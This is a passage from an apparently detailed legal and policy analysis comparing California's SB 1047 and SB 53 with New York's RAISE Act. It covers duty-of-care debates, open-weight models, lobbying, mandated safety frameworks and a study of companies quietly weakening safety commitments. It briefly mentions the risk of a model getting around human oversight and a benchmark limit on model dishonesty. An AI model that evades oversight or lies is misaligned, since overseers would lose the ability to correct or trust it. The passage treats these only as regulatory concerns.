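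The governor would have appointed five of the nine members of the Board of Frontier Models: one from the open-source community, one from the AI industry, and one expert each in weapons of mass destruction, AI safety and the cybersecurity of critical infrastructure. Legislative leaders would have appointed the other four. No member could have a financial interest in a company the board regulated, which would have made the industry seat hard to fill.

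The board would have approved the Government Operations Agency's rules on thresholds and audits and its yearly guidance on preventing critical harm, but not the models themselves. Developers would only have had to "consider" that guidance, but a developer that ignored it would have had trouble persuading a court that it had taken reasonable care.

### New York's ban on deployment

The RAISE Act as passed served the same purpose with simpler rules. Under the text published by the New York State Senate, a large developer had to put "appropriate safeguards" in place before deploying a frontier model, and could not deploy it if doing so would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Deployment included a company's own use of the model, except for training, evaluation or legal compliance.

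The act did not define "unreasonable" and gave courts no list of factors. The developer would have first decided what counted as unreasonable. If the Attorney General disagreed, she could have sued for a penalty or asked a court to stop the deployment.

Suppose a model can help someone make a nerve agent, and its safeguards fail once in fifty attempts. The developer might call the remaining risk reasonable because few users would try and fewer would have the materials. To contest that, the Attorney General would have needed the test results. The act required developers to keep those results but expressly gave her access only to the safety protocol. SB 1047 was stronger here because it required developers to send the state the outcome of their assessment every year.

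New York's sponsors had already left out much of what made SB 1047 unpopular. The RAISE Act had no duties before training, no computing-cluster checks and no new board. Mondaq's *New York Advances Frontier AI Bill* interpreted the absence of a "kill switch" as a response to criticism of the California bill. The ban on unreasonable risk was the main provision the two bills still shared.

### A duty of care compared with a duty to publish

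Suppose a developer's published framework calls for one afternoon of testing whether a model gives advice on weapons. The developer runs the tests, finds nothing and releases the model. If it has described all this honestly and covered the required topics, it has probably complied with SB 53. Under SB 1047, the Attorney General could have argued that one afternoon was careless because other developers tested for weeks.

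A second laboratory promises six weeks of testing and stops after four. It has broken its own framework and therefore violated SB 53, although it tested far more thoroughly than the first. Companies have a reason to promise little when a law enforces only their own promises. SB 1047 would also have required developers to follow their protocols, so the second laboratory would have violated it too, but so would the first.

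Anthropic (2024) raised this problem in a letter to Newsom on 21 August 2024, before either final law existed. It warned that if the law required only transparency, companies could declare very weak practices and face only public disapproval. It also wanted "harder incentives", such as liability for catastrophes, private regulators or insurance rules.

Publishing a framework can still support a duty of care indirectly, because ordinary negligence law still applies in both states. That law helps only after someone has been hurt, but the victim's lawyer could then use the company's framework, or a rival's better one, as evidence of what a careful developer does.

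### The amendments of August 2024

The Assembly Appropriations Committee softened SB 1047 with amendments in mid-August 2024. Three weeks earlier, Anthropic (2024) had written to the committee's chair, Buffy Wicks, declining to support the bill as it stood but promising support if the legislature made all the changes Anthropic listed.

Anthropic's main objection was to "pre-harm enforcement", which would let the state seek large penalties from a developer for inadequate precautions even when nothing had gone wrong. Anthropic argued that nobody yet knew which precautions worked. Its leaders had spent months drafting the company's own safety policy, and the first product launch under it still exposed many ambiguities. Anthropic preferred a system of deterrence in which companies would design their own protocols, but would face penalties for dishonesty about them and liability if a defect in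 a protocol contributed to a catastrophe.

| | Before August | What Anthropic asked for | Enrolled text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | "Reasonable assurance" against critical harm | Protocol quality as a factor in judging reasonable care | Reasonable care, with four factors |
| Penalties before any harm | Available | Only for missing or unfollowed protocols, false statements and imminent catastrophe | Only for an imminent risk or threat to public safety |
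| Regulator | A new Frontier Model Division | No division | Existing agency, overseen by a board of nine instead of five |
| Safety statement to the state | Under penalty of perjury | No mention of perjury | Signed statement without that penalty |
| Tests | Specified before training | Less detail before training | Recorded before release |
| Protocol | Sent to the division | Published with redactions | Published with redactions |
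| Price schedules for models and computing | Uniform | No rule | No rule |
| Cluster checks | Required | No rule | Required |
| Deadline for incident reports | 72 hours | 15 days | 72 hours |

Anthropic was the most visible source of these changes, and TechRepublic credited the company in its headline, *Controversial California AI Law Moves Forward with Amendments from Anthropic*. Calvin attributes the changes more widely, to talks with industry, academics and open-source developers.

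Changing "reasonable assurance" to "reasonable care" swapped an unfamiliar phrase for one courts have interpreted for generations. The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz (2024) had complained on 2 August that the only guidance on "reasonable assurance" was that it did not mean certainty. The new wording also shifted the focus from the outcome to the developer's conduct.

The limit on penalties was a larger concession. But the Attorney General could still have asked a court for an injunction before any harm occurred, which Anthropic continued to think could lead to overreach. In its August letter, Anthropic described the result as halfway between its own proposal and the original bill. It concluded that the bill's benefits "likely outweigh its costs", but said it was not certain.

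### Whether anyone could foresee the harm

The argument for a duty of care starts from the claim that catastrophic harm was foreseeable, since people can only guard against dangers they have reason to expect. Anthropic wrote in August 2024 that its work with biodefence and cybersecurity experts pointed to serious misuse in perhaps one to three years.

In *Letter to CA state leadership from Professors Bengio, Hinton, Lessig, & Russell*, Bengio, Hinton and colleagues (2024) called the bill the "bare minimum" for effective regulation. Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton are two of the most prominent researchers in deep learning, the technique behind these models. The other signatories were the Harvard law professor Lawrence Lessig and the computer scientist Stuart Russell. A week later, Bengio (2024) replied to Fei-Fei Li's criticism of the bill, writing that its requirements were light and addressed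 foreseeable risks.

Zoe Lofgren, a California congresswoman and the senior Democrat on the US House science committee, made the best case against this claim. In her letter of 7 August, published by House Science Committee Democrats (2024), she wrote that there was little scientific evidence of mass casualties from advanced models, and that the bill largely ignored the discrimination, misinformation and fake sexual images already hurting people. She added that AI safety science was at an early stage and that developers had no standard tests to confirm that a model was dangerous.

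Supporters were making a claim about the next few years, and the lack of past disasters is weak evidence about models that did not yet exist. A duty of reasonable care would also require less of developers if the risk turned out to be small, although they would still have to do the paperwork. Harm from deepfakes is a reason to pass other laws, and Newsom signed several in September 2024.

Lofgren's point about testing is harder to answer, because without accepted tests an honest developer cannot know whether it has done enough, and a court has little to judge it by. Anthropic accepted that the science was immature but concluded that the law should leave the methods open and give companies a reason to develop better ones. The reasonable-care standard does this, but it leaves developers unsure whether they have complied until a court rules.

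### Whether the developer should answer for a user's crime

Supporters also had to show that developers are well placed to prevent the harm. In its July letter, Anthropic contrasted AI models with laptops. If a terrorist uses a laptop to plan an attack, nobody blames the manufacturer, which could not realistically have prevented it. But a developer can train its model to refuse, so Anthropic thought developers should have a duty to investigate catastrophic uses and take reasonable steps to prevent them.

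More than a hundred current and former employees of AI companies took the same view in September. They called it "feasible and appropriate" for developers to test for severe harms and build safeguards, according to Axios' *Employees at top AI firms back California's AI bill* (2024). Signatories included Jan Leike, who had led a safety team at OpenAI.

Andreessen Horowitz replied that misuse is the user's act. Federal law already makes it a crime to build biological weapons or carry out large cyberattacks, and the firm argued that the state should punish that conduct rather than regulate the technology. It wrote that regulation of technology normally begins when a product reaches consumers.

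Criminal law is a poor defence against someone who is prepared to die or expects never to be caught. Courts already recognise this in negligence cases, and can hold a landlord responsible for a burglary if he ignored a broken lock. SB 1047 also covered harm caused by a model acting on its own. The objection doesn't address that harm, because there may be no criminal user to punish.

The bill held a developer responsible for harm only if the developer's own creation, storage, use or release of the model had caused or materially enabled it. Calvin gives the example of a criminal who modifies a safe model but could just as easily have built a dangerous one from scratch. The original developer would not be liable in that case.

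### Open-weight models

The objection was most serious for developers who publish their weights. Mozilla, EleutherAI and Hugging Face (2024), three organisations that build or host open software and models, wrote to Wiener on 8 August that the bill needed improvement to avoid harming the open-source community. Bloomberg Law's *AI Startups Push to Limit or Kill California Public Safety Bill* describes another letter, in which start-ups complained that companies have little or no control over a model once someone has downloaded it. In the same article, Li called the bill "troubling" and worried that it would concentrate the technology in a few large companies.

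Stanford law professor Mark Lemley said in Stanford Law School's *Is a “Rogue AI” Catastrophe Coming?* that a developer who publishes a model cannot track how others change it or make sure that an off switch still works.

Wiener (2024) had answered the point about shutdown in a letter of 1 July to Andreessen Horowitz and the start-up investor Y Combinator, which said that the requirement applied only to models within the developer's control. Andreessen Horowitz disagreed, pointing out that the text at the time applied this limit only to derivatives, so the original model had to have a kill switch wherever it was. The enrolled text settled the matter in Wiener's favour by referring to "a covered model controlled by a developer".

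Lofgren had a different worry about shutdown, that nobody would build a business on a model whose developer could "pull the plug". But companies that sell access to a model can already withdraw it, and customers build on those models anyway.

The duty of care remained after the correction to the shutdown clause. Before publishing a model's weights, a developer still had to consider what others could do by modifying the model, including removing its safeguards, and could not publish if the risk was unreasonable. It had to judge that risk correctly before release because, unlike a company that sells access, it could not watch how people used the model and tighten its filters when it saw abuse.

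That is a small burden for a model with no dangerous abilities. But if a model would give real help with a biological weapon once someone had removed its safeguards, the duty could have amounted to a ban on publishing its weights. Wiener was right that SB 1047 did not ban open-weight models in general, but it could have stopped the release of the most capable ones, as his critics said. Whether that would have been a flaw depends on how dangerous those models are. Lofgren cited a July 2024 federal report that advised against restricting open weights at that time and recommended monitoring them for risks.

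### Whether existing law was enough

Anyone injured by a careless developer can already sue for negligence, so supporters had to explain what a new statute would add. Their explanations were hard to reconcile. Anthropic wanted the bill because it would clarify that developers share responsibility for foreseeable misuse. Wiener, trying to reassure start-ups, emphasised how little it added. He wrote that existing liability was far broader, because any victim could sue over any model, whereas only the Attorney General could sue under SB 1047.

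Wiener also wrote that the state could sue only if a catastrophe had occurred, which understated the bill's reach. Three weeks later, Anthropic objected that the state could seek penalties without any harm, and Calvin presents the limit on such penalties as new in August.

Andreessen Horowitz argued that the bill did create new liability. Contracts between software companies and their customers often rule out negligence claims for purely financial losses, and product liability normally applies only once a company has sold or distributed something. SB 1047 would have imposed duties before that point, backed by penalties and court orders.

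Andreessen Horowitz had the stronger legal argument in this exchange, but that argument also supports the bill. If existing law leaves financial losses uncompensated and applies only after a product is released, it gives developers too little reason to guard against a one-time disaster.

A further gap exists regardless of contracts, because a company worth $2 billion cannot pay for a $50 billion disaster. If a precaution cuts the chance of that disaster by one in a thousand, it saves society $50 million on average but saves the company only about $2 million, because the company cannot lose more than it has. A company concerned only with its own losses would refuse to spend $10 million on it. Rules that apply before the harm can correct this in a way that lawsuits afterwards cannot.

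In its letter of 21 August, OpenAI (2024) supported the bill's aim of safe development but opposed the bill, mainly because it wanted federal rules. It did not criticise the standard of reasonable care.

The August amendments did not satisfy the bill's opponents in Congress either. On 19 August, House Science Committee Democrats (2024) thanked the legislature for the added flexibility and clarity but told the Assembly's speaker that "substantial problems" remained. OpenAI wrote in its letter that Nancy Pelosi and other members of California's delegation had also criticised the bill, and that members had taken the rare step of asking Newsom to veto it.

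### The veto message

In his veto message, Newsom (2024) argued mainly that size was the wrong trigger, that the bill ignored how a system was deployed, and that it could give the public a false sense of security.

Newsom wrote that "smaller, specialized models" might prove as dangerous as the ones the bill covered, or more so, and he was right that small models can be dangerous. SB 1047 had no good way to cover them. From 2027 a state agency could have lowered the compute threshold, but it could not have changed the $100 million cost test, which was in the statute, so cheap models would have stayed outside the law.

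Newsom's concern in 2024 about small, specialised models was a reason to cover more models, but his veto left large and small ones equally unregulated. SB 53 keeps SB 1047's compute threshold, so it doesn't cover those small models either.

His second criticism was that SB 1047 did not consider whether a system worked in a high-risk environment, made critical decisions or used sensitive data, and applied strict standards to "even the most basic functions" of a large system. The description is accurate. The setting matters a great deal for harms such as biased hiring or a wrong diagnosis, but much less for the harms in SB 1047, because someone who wants help with a pathogen can ask the same general-purpose chatbot that other people use to summarise emails.

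The criticism does apply to very large specialised models, such as a weather-forecasting system, which SB 1047 would have covered but SB 53 leaves out. Otherwise, SB 53's requirements do not depend on where a company deploys its models.

Newsom offered no evidence for the claim about false security, which would be hard to prove or disprove. Any partial law may well lead people to relax when they hear that a state has regulated AI. SB 53 seems at least as likely as SB 1047 to have that effect, because it does not require a developer's precautions to be adequate.

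The demand for evidence is the most persuasive part of the message. Newsom wanted rules based on an "empirical trajectory analysis" of what AI systems can do and where they are heading, which is close to Lofgren's complaint about immature science. Both wrote of the need to "guard against demonstrable risks to public safety", so his staff may have had her letter at hand. Yet he also wrote that California must not wait for a catastrophe. A duty of reasonable care suits that position fairly well, because it can apply before regulators know which precautions work.

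Newsom's stated reasons explain why he rejected the bill's scope, but not why its replacement has no duty to prevent harm. He did not object to the duty of care by name, and he did not mention the shutdown requirement, open-weight models or liability for misuse, the main subjects of the letters. He called for safety protocols and "severe consequences for bad actors".

### What the working group recommended instead

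The working group that Newsom appointed gave a fuller rationale for disclosure. Its members saw the same shortage of evidence that Lofgren did, and thought the law could fix it. Developers know far more about their models than outsiders do, so the group recommended requiring them to share more of what they know.

The group said the public knew too little about how developers acquire their data, how they handle safety and security, what they test before release, and what happens once people use their models. It drew a lesson from the tobacco companies, which knew about the dangers of smoking long before they admitted them. It also wanted outside evaluators to have legal protection for good-faith testing, much as security researchers have when they look for flaws in software.

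These proposals suit a period when nobody knows which precautions work. If companies publish their methods and incidents, legislators can later see which methods failed and write firmer rules. Disclosure is also little harder for open-weight developers than for others, so it avoids the hardest argument over SB 1047.

The weakness, which Anthropic had identified, is that a company can disclose a poor precaution and carry on. The group left room for stronger rules later but did not recommend a general duty of care.

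Senator Scott Wiener followed this approach closely. His office's *WHAT THEY ARE SAYING* presented SB 53 as enacting the group's recommendations on safety protocols, incidents and whistleblowers. In the draft that the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection analysed in July 2025, the shutdown requirement had been reduced to a matter of disclosure.

### How New York's ban disappeared

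By the time the RAISE Act reached Hochul in December 2025, the largest developers were weeks away from having to comply with SB 53, which strengthened the case for copying that law. If New York had kept its ban, a company could have met every California requirement and still broken the law by releasing the same model in New York.

Hochul gave this as her public reason when she announced the agreement, which she described as building on California's framework to create a common benchmark for two leading technology states. Like Newsom, she did not publicly argue that a ban on unreasonable risk was wrong in itself.

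The sponsors, Bores and Gounardes, had little leverage because Hochul could still veto the act. They gave up the deployment ban, the separate duty to have appropriate safeguards, and their own definition of a large developer. In return, they kept the 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents, compared with California's usual 15 days, and gained a state office that can make rules.

With these additions, New York's law requires developers to tell the state more, and sooner, than California's does, but it does not restore the state's power to object that a model is too dangerous to release.

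### Lobbying and campaign money

The campaign against SB 1047 was public and well funded. Transformer's *Tech companies are trying to kill California's AI regulation bill* reports that Andreessen Horowitz, which managed $42 billion, set up a website with a form letter for Californians to send to their representatives. The site claimed the bill would let China take the lead in AI.

Y Combinator organised a letter from start-ups claiming that developers could go to jail "simply for failing to anticipate misuse". Wiener called this categorically false, because perjury requires a deliberate lie. Andreessen Horowitz defended the concern on the narrower ground that executives would have to swear to guesses about uncertain risks. The August amendments removed the perjury clause, so the claim had no basis in the bill that Newsom vetoed.

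In 2025 some of the same investors began putting money into elections. Andreessen Horowitz and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, were among the first backers of Leading the Future, a super PAC that began with more than $100 million in commitments. A super PAC can spend unlimited sums on elections as long as it does not coordinate with candidates. In November 2025 Leading the Future named Bores, who was running for Congress in Manhattan, as its first target. The RAISE Act had passed both houses by then but had not yet reached the governor.

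The timing of the announcement made it a warning to other legislators, and Hochul was preparing to run for re-election in 2026. She therefore had a possible motive to avoid a fight with the industry, but that does not show that money determined the text. She also had a simpler reason to prefer SB 53's wording, since the companies already had to comply with it.

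## Safety frameworks and transparency reports that developers must publish

After legislators dropped the duty to prevent harm, both final laws centered on two documents that developers must publish. A large frontier developer must publish a frontier AI framework, which explains how it deals with catastrophic risk across all its frontier models. Every frontier developer must publish a transparency report when it releases a new frontier model. New York copied these duties from California nearly word for word.

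### What a framework must cover

Under SB 53, in the text that AGORA reproduces, the framework must describe how the developer approaches ten matters:

1. building national, international and industry standards into the framework;
2. setting thresholds for capabilities that could pose a catastrophic risk, and assessing whether a model has reached them;
3. applying safeguards based on the results of those assessments;
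4. reviewing the assessments and safeguards before deciding to release a model or use it extensively inside the company;
5. using outside parties to assess the risks and the safeguards;
6. revising the framework, and deciding when a model has changed enough to need a new transparency report;
7. protecting unreleased model weights from theft or tampering;
8. identifying and responding to critical safety incidents;
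9. setting up internal governance to make sure staff follow these processes;
10. managing risks from the company's own use of its models, including the risk that a model gets around human oversight.

The law requires developers to address these topics but sets no minimum standard for any of them. One developer could set its threshold at a model that helps a complete novice make a pathogen, and another at a model that helps a trained biologist do so, and both would have covered the second item. A developer could arguably meet even the requirement to describe its approach to outside testing by writing that it relies on its own staff.

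A large frontier developer must "write, implement, comply with" and publish its framework, which makes the promises in it legally binding. If a framework says a committee will review every launch, the developer fails to implement it by never appointing the committee, and fails to comply with it if the committee exists but skips a launch.

How much the duty to comply constrains a company depends on how the company words its promises. *Silent Revision* (Zhu, 2026), a study of how companies revise these documents, gives the example of a promise that a safety case (a structured argument that a model is safe enough) "will be updated" through adversarial testing. In the later version, safety cases "may be updated if deemed necessary". A company that never updated its safety case would break the earlier promise, but it is hard to see how any company could break the later one.

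The developer must review its framework at least once a year and update it "as appropriate", so a review can end with no change. If it makes a material modification (neither law defines "material"), it must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days.

Because developers have 30 days to publish changes to their frameworks, a developer could loosen its framework on 1 March, release a model under the looser rules on 2 March and publish the new text on 31 March. The Attorney General could argue that the developer had to comply with its published framework, which on 2 March was still the old one. That seems the better reading, but the statute does not settle it.

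### "Approaches" in California, "handles" in New York

The two states' framework duties differ mainly in a few words. SB 53 requires the framework to describe how the developer "approaches" the ten matters. In the text published by the New York State Senate, the framework must describe "in detail" how the developer "handles" them. When a legislature copies another law but changes some of the words, courts often presume that it intended a different meaning.

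Suppose a framework's only sentence on outside testing is "We involve external experts where appropriate." In California the company could argue that this sentence describes its approach. In New York the Attorney General could argue that the framework is not detailed because it does not specify which experts are involved, at what stage, or with what access to the model. New York's law penalises a failure to publish "a compliant document", so the lack of detail could be a violation even if the company had tested its models well.

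"Handles" also suggests actual practice, while "approaches" could cover a statement of general policy. This difference matters less, because a company that doesn't follow its own framework faces liability in both states anyway.

New York's wording still does not require any particular level of safety, so a developer could satisfy it by precisely describing a weak test. But it makes vagueness riskier, and vagueness is the easiest way for a developer to avoid making a promise that the state can enforce. New York's new office could also make rules on how much detail is enough, and under the act it may require companies to send it their frameworks.

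Most companies will probably publish one framework for both states. If they write it to New York's standard, California benefits too, because SB 53 requires developers to follow their own frameworks.

### What goes into a transparency report

A developer must publish its transparency report before or when it deploys a new frontier model or a "substantially modified version" of an existing one. Deploying a model means making it available to a third party, but not if the main purpose is to develop or evaluate the model. A company can therefore let outside testers use an unreleased model without first publishing a report.

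| Every frontier developer | Large frontier developers also summarise |
|---|---|
| Its website | Its assessments of catastrophic risk under the framework |
| A way for people to contact it | The results of those assessments |
| The model's release date | How far outside evaluators took part |
| Supported languages | Other steps it took to follow the framework for this model |
| Types of output, such as text or images | |
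| Intended uses | |
| General restrictions on use | |

The basic report contains almost nothing about safety, and a company could take most of it from a product page. The additions for large developers are more useful because they let outsiders compare the tests a company promised in its framework with what it reports having done for a particular model.

Under SB 53, a system card that contains the required information counts as the transparency report. Large companies were already publishing system cards voluntarily to describe a new model's abilities, tests and safeguards, and these documents now have legal consequences. The law encourages but does not require developers to match or exceed the industry's best practice in their reports.

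Deciding when a model has changed substantially is harder. On 12 February 2026, Google released an updated version of Deep Think, a mode of its Gemini 3 model that spends longer on difficult problems. *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, by Gallagher, reports that the update scored 84.6% on the reasoning benchmark ARC-AGI-2, compared with 31.1% for Gemini 3 Pro. Gallagher writes for the Midas Project, a watchdog group that tracks AI companies' safety policies. When the group asked about new risk evaluations, Google replied that Deep Think ran on Gemini 3 Pro and that the existing evaluations applied. It later added that the update had also passed further safety tests.

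Seven days after the update, Google launched Gemini 3.1 Pro and published a separate model card for it. Gallagher infers that Deep Think had already been running on the new model, which is plausible but unproven. If so, SB 53 would have required a report on 12 February. If Google had only let an old model run longer before answering, it is less clear whether a report was required, because the statute refers to a modified model and leaves the developer to explain in its framework which changes count.

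### Redactions

A developer may redact parts of its framework or reports when necessary to protect trade secrets, its cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. It must describe what kind of information it removed and why, as far as it can without revealing the protected information, and keep the full text for five years.

Some redactions are unavoidable, because a report that listed the questions a model had answered about nerve agents would itself be dangerous. But trade secrets are a broader category, and a company could argue that they include its test methods or the exact level of a threshold. The company decides what to redact, and neither law gives the public a way to contest the decision. The main safeguard is the unredacted copy the company retains, which the state could demand in an investigation.

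### Materially false or misleading statements

Both laws forbid frontier developers of any size to make statements that are materially false or misleading about the catastrophic risks their frontier models pose, or about what they are doing to manage those risks. They also prohibit large frontier developers from making such statements about whether they have implemented and followed their frameworks.

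The ban also covers statements outside the required documents. If a company's tests found that a model helps with biological weapons, the ban could apply to a blog post, legislative testimony or an interview in which an executive denies it. A statement can also mislead by omission, as when a developer reports that a model refused 99% of dangerous requests without saying that testers tried only the crudest ones.

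SB 53 makes an exception for a statement that was "made in good faith and was reasonable under the circumstances". Both conditions must be met, so a sincere belief is no defence if the developer had no reasonable basis for it. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection lists this exception among the late changes to the bill. The exception suits a field in which a careful test can give the wrong answer, because it would probably protect a developer that honestly reported such a test.

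The exception covers only statements. If a company skips a test because it misread its own framework in good faith, the exception may excuse its claim to have complied, but not the skipped test.

### No minimum level of safety

Under both laws, a developer can comply with a poor framework, a weakness Anthropic had warned of in 2024. It can also weaken a good framework, as long as it explains why. Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law*, quotes Tyler Johnston, the founder of the Midas Project, on how little SB 53 requires: "basically just adopt a voluntary safety plan of your choice", be honest about it and don't violate it. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) argues that the law has no systematic way of verifying that developers meet even these requirements.

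Supporters compare SB 53 with the earlier situation, in which no AI statute penalized a company for breaking its promises. Anthropic defended the law in December 2025, arguing that companies could no longer "quietly" abandon such commitments. The word "quietly" is a fair qualification, because the law still allows companies to abandon them openly.

Another defence is that legislators would choose the wrong standards. Gallagher attributes this view to Dean Ball, a writer on AI policy, who has argued that AI changes too fast for policymakers to define best practices and that SB 53's lack of prescribed standards may be a strength. Gallagher accepts that officials should not write the technical rules, but objects to letting the regulated companies write them instead. Gallagher would like something like the system for company accounts, in which a separate expert body writes the standards under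 a federal regulator's supervision.

Publicity might also push companies to improve even without a minimum standard. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) cites research in which companies often responded to public assessment, particularly when their reputation affected hiring or relations with regulators.

Bad publicity may well persuade a company to adopt a minor safeguard, such as two more weeks of testing. It is much less likely to persuade one to hold back its best model for six months while competitors sell theirs. A binding rule would matter most for safeguards this demanding.

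### Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy

Anthropic's February 2026 rewrite of its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) looks like the case the critics had predicted. Under the original policy, published in September 2023, Anthropic would apply specified safeguards or pause if a model reached a certain level of capability.

Anthropic's earlier safety framework promised that if a model in training became capable enough to require a security standard that Anthropic had not yet met, the company would "pause training" until it met the standard. Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, replaced this with a promise to delay development as needed if Anthropic has a significant lead over its competitors. The promise lapses if Anthropic believes it has lost its lead.

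Gallagher quotes Holden Karnofsky, who helped design the original policy, on why Anthropic changed it. Karnofsky said the old rules created "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems lack relevant capabilities", because admitting they had them could have forced a ruinous slowdown. He did not think Anthropic had made unreasonable judgements under that pressure. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief scientist, said the company could not make commitments alone while competitors were "blazing ahead".

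Whether SB 53 had anything to do with this depends on which document is Anthropic's framework under the law. When Anthropic endorsed the bill in September 2025, it cited its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) as an example of the practices the law would formalise. But in December it published a separate Frontier Compliance Framework, which it said it would use for SB 53, while the RSP would "remain our voluntary safety policy". Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) also describes itself as voluntary.

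Anthropic therefore did not break SB 53 by dropping the pause from its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), and the law did not require it to explain the change. Of the duties in this part of the law, only the ban on false statements clearly applies to the RSP, because that ban covers any claim a developer makes about how it manages catastrophic risk.

If Anthropic had made the RSP its legal framework instead, its commitment to pause would have been enforceable from 1 January until 24 February. Anthropic would then have had to publish version 3.0 with a justification, and it did publish a long one. The law could have penalised Anthropic for failing to pause during those eight weeks, but it would still have allowed the company to drop the commitment.

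The case supports both of the critics' points, that a company can weaken its legal framework if it explains why and that it can keep its most demanding promises out of that framework. Gallagher considers Anthropic's compliance framework much thinner than its RSP, with risk tiers but no binding safeguards attached to them. Anthropic says the framework covers its tiered evaluations, approach to safeguards, protection of model weights and response to incidents.

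A reasonable argument for having two documents is that if every sentence in a safety policy could lead to a penalty, the company's lawyers would remove the ambitious ones, and the public would know less about what the company was trying to do. But having two documents also means that the state cannot enforce the ambitious sentences.

Zhu found that version 3.0 of the RSP dropped its commitments on security audits, and that related text appears in the compliance framework. The commitment is now legally binding but much less specific. The old policy described independent checks of the company's threat models and periodic attacks by renowned outside experts, while the July 2026 compliance framework describes security controls as "regularly tested and independently reviewed".

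Anthropic has also revised the compliance framework three times, on 2 March, 8 June and 24 July 2026. The March revision changed the risk tiers in all four of its categories of systemic risk, "to better align with our evolving threat models and capability assessments", according to its changelog. SB 53's duty to justify changes applied most plainly to this revision. Zhu found that Anthropic had removed the three earlier texts from the site that hosted them, so an outsider cannot tell whether the new tiers were stricter or looser. SB 53 requires a developer to publish the new version but not to keep the old one available.

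### What the other developers have published

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* is its framework under SB 53 and also summarises its safety practices for the European Union's code of practice. OpenAI (2026) published it on 28 May, almost five months after SB 53 took effect. Like Anthropic, OpenAI kept its older policy, the Preparedness Framework, which it called "the foundation" of its approach. The older policy includes internal practices that the law does not require.

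xAI published a Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework on 30 December 2025, two days before the law took effect, and replaced it on 30 June 2026. Microsoft, Meta and Google DeepMind each revised an existing safety policy between February and April. Zhu studied these policies as the companies' general rules on catastrophic risk, and a company may use a different document to comply with SB 53, as Anthropic does.

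The table shows how Zhu classified the changes in each revision. "Weakened" includes commitments that the company removed or moved to another document.

| Developer | Revised policy | Weakened | Strengthened | Added | Company's account of the changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Responsible Scaling Policy 3.0, February 2026 | 56 | 4 | 26 | Long announcement |
| Microsoft | Frontier Governance Framework, February 2026 | 9 | 4 | 8 | Changelog |
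| Meta | Advanced AI Scaling Framework, April 2026 | 11 | 13 | 57 | Changelog |
| Google DeepMind | Frontier Safety Framework 3.1, April 2026 | 6 | 10 | 11 | Changelog |
| xAI | Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework, June 2026 | 24 | 10 | 10 | None found |

Meta, for example, openly weakened its safety policy. The old version ruled out releasing a model in the "high" risk category. The new one allows release if Meta has strong evidence that its safeguards reduce the risk to moderate, and the changelog describes the move from "Do not release" to "Deploy with mitigations". SB 53 would allow this change, assuming the policy is the framework Meta publishes to comply with the law and Meta gave a reason for the revision.

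Microsoft used to promise to discuss improvements to its framework every six months. It now promises to do so at least every twelve months, and wrote in its changelog that it adjusted the timing "to align with regulatory obligations". The new schedule matches the minimum set by SB 53 and the European code, which both require a yearly review.

xAI's revision is more troubling. The December version had a numerical limit on dishonesty. xAI would release a model only if it lied less than half the time on a benchmark called MASK. The June version replaced this with a general judgement on whether each risk is acceptable. Zhu found no changelog, announcement or other explanation for any of the 44 material changes. If this is xAI's framework under SB 53, a missing justification would breach one of the law's simplest duties. Zhu does not make that accusation, but the Attorney General could check it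 without any knowledge of how AI models work.

### What independent reviews found

The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for stricter control of advanced AI, graded companies' frameworks shortly before SB 53 took effect. Its *AI Safety Index* (2025) used four indicators and gave Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind a C+ each, and xAI and Meta a D+ each. Of the three Chinese companies, Z.ai received a D-, and DeepSeek and Alibaba Cloud each received an F.

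By July 2026, as legal deadlines approached, five of these companies (Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI) had published fuller frameworks. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) still concluded that the frameworks had "weak teeth" and sometimes lacked numerical thresholds, truly independent audits and clear rules about who makes decisions. SB 53 requires none of these, although a framework must address thresholds, outside assessment and governance.

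Zhu asked a narrower question, which was whether readers could tell from a company's own explanation what it had changed. He collected every public version he could retrieve of the safety policies of twelve developers and traced 710 commitments through twelve revisions. A change was material if it altered, for example, what a commitment covered, what triggered it or how firmly it bound the company. For each material change, he checked whether the company's account identified it, mentioned only its general area, or left it out. The strict measure of silence combines the last two:

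strict silent rate = (changes left out + changes mentioned only in general terms) / all material changes

For version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy, this rate is (27 + 31) / 86, or 67%. Anthropic explained at length why it was giving up its pause commitment, but did not mention, for instance, that it had dropped a promise to keep a list of capabilities that might need stronger safeguards. Across the eight revisions for which companies published any account of their changes, the strict rate was 64%. The rate was 30% when counting only changes the company left out completely.

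Three quarters of the changes to existing commitments (230 of 306) weakened, removed or relocated them. On a strict measure, companies were silent about 70% of these changes, compared with 52% of the changes that strengthened a commitment. On a looser measure, the figures were 33% and 30%. Companies seem to mention both kinds of change about equally often, but to be vaguer when they weaken, remove or relocate a commitment.

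The numbers are somewhat uncertain. Anthropic's Claude models did much of the initial coding, including of Anthropic's own policies, and Zhu settled the disputed cases himself. No other person coded the changes independently. Two other Claude models checked a sample and agreed with his final codes in 94% of cases on whether a company had mentioned a change at all, but in only 76% when they also had to judge whether the mention was specific enough. The general picture is probably right, but the exact rates depend on how specific a mention must be to count.

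Zhu also compared revisions from before and after SB 53 took effect. The strict silent rate was 60% before and 67% after, so the duty to justify changes did not coincide with more openness. This is weak evidence about the law because only five of the revisions came afterwards, and they include Anthropic's voluntary policy and one by Naver, a South Korean company.

He proposes a modest amendment that would require developers either to list every material change and say whether it made the commitment stronger or weaker, or to publish a redline, which is a copy of the document with all edits marked. Anthropic already publishes redlines for most revisions of the RSP, but it did not publish one for version 3.0, the largest revision. When Zhu traced the much smaller revision that followed, the redline marked all five material changes, while the written summaries clearly identified only three. A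 company could still lower its standards under the amendment, but it would be much harder to do so unnoticed.

### The complaint about GPT-5.3-Codex

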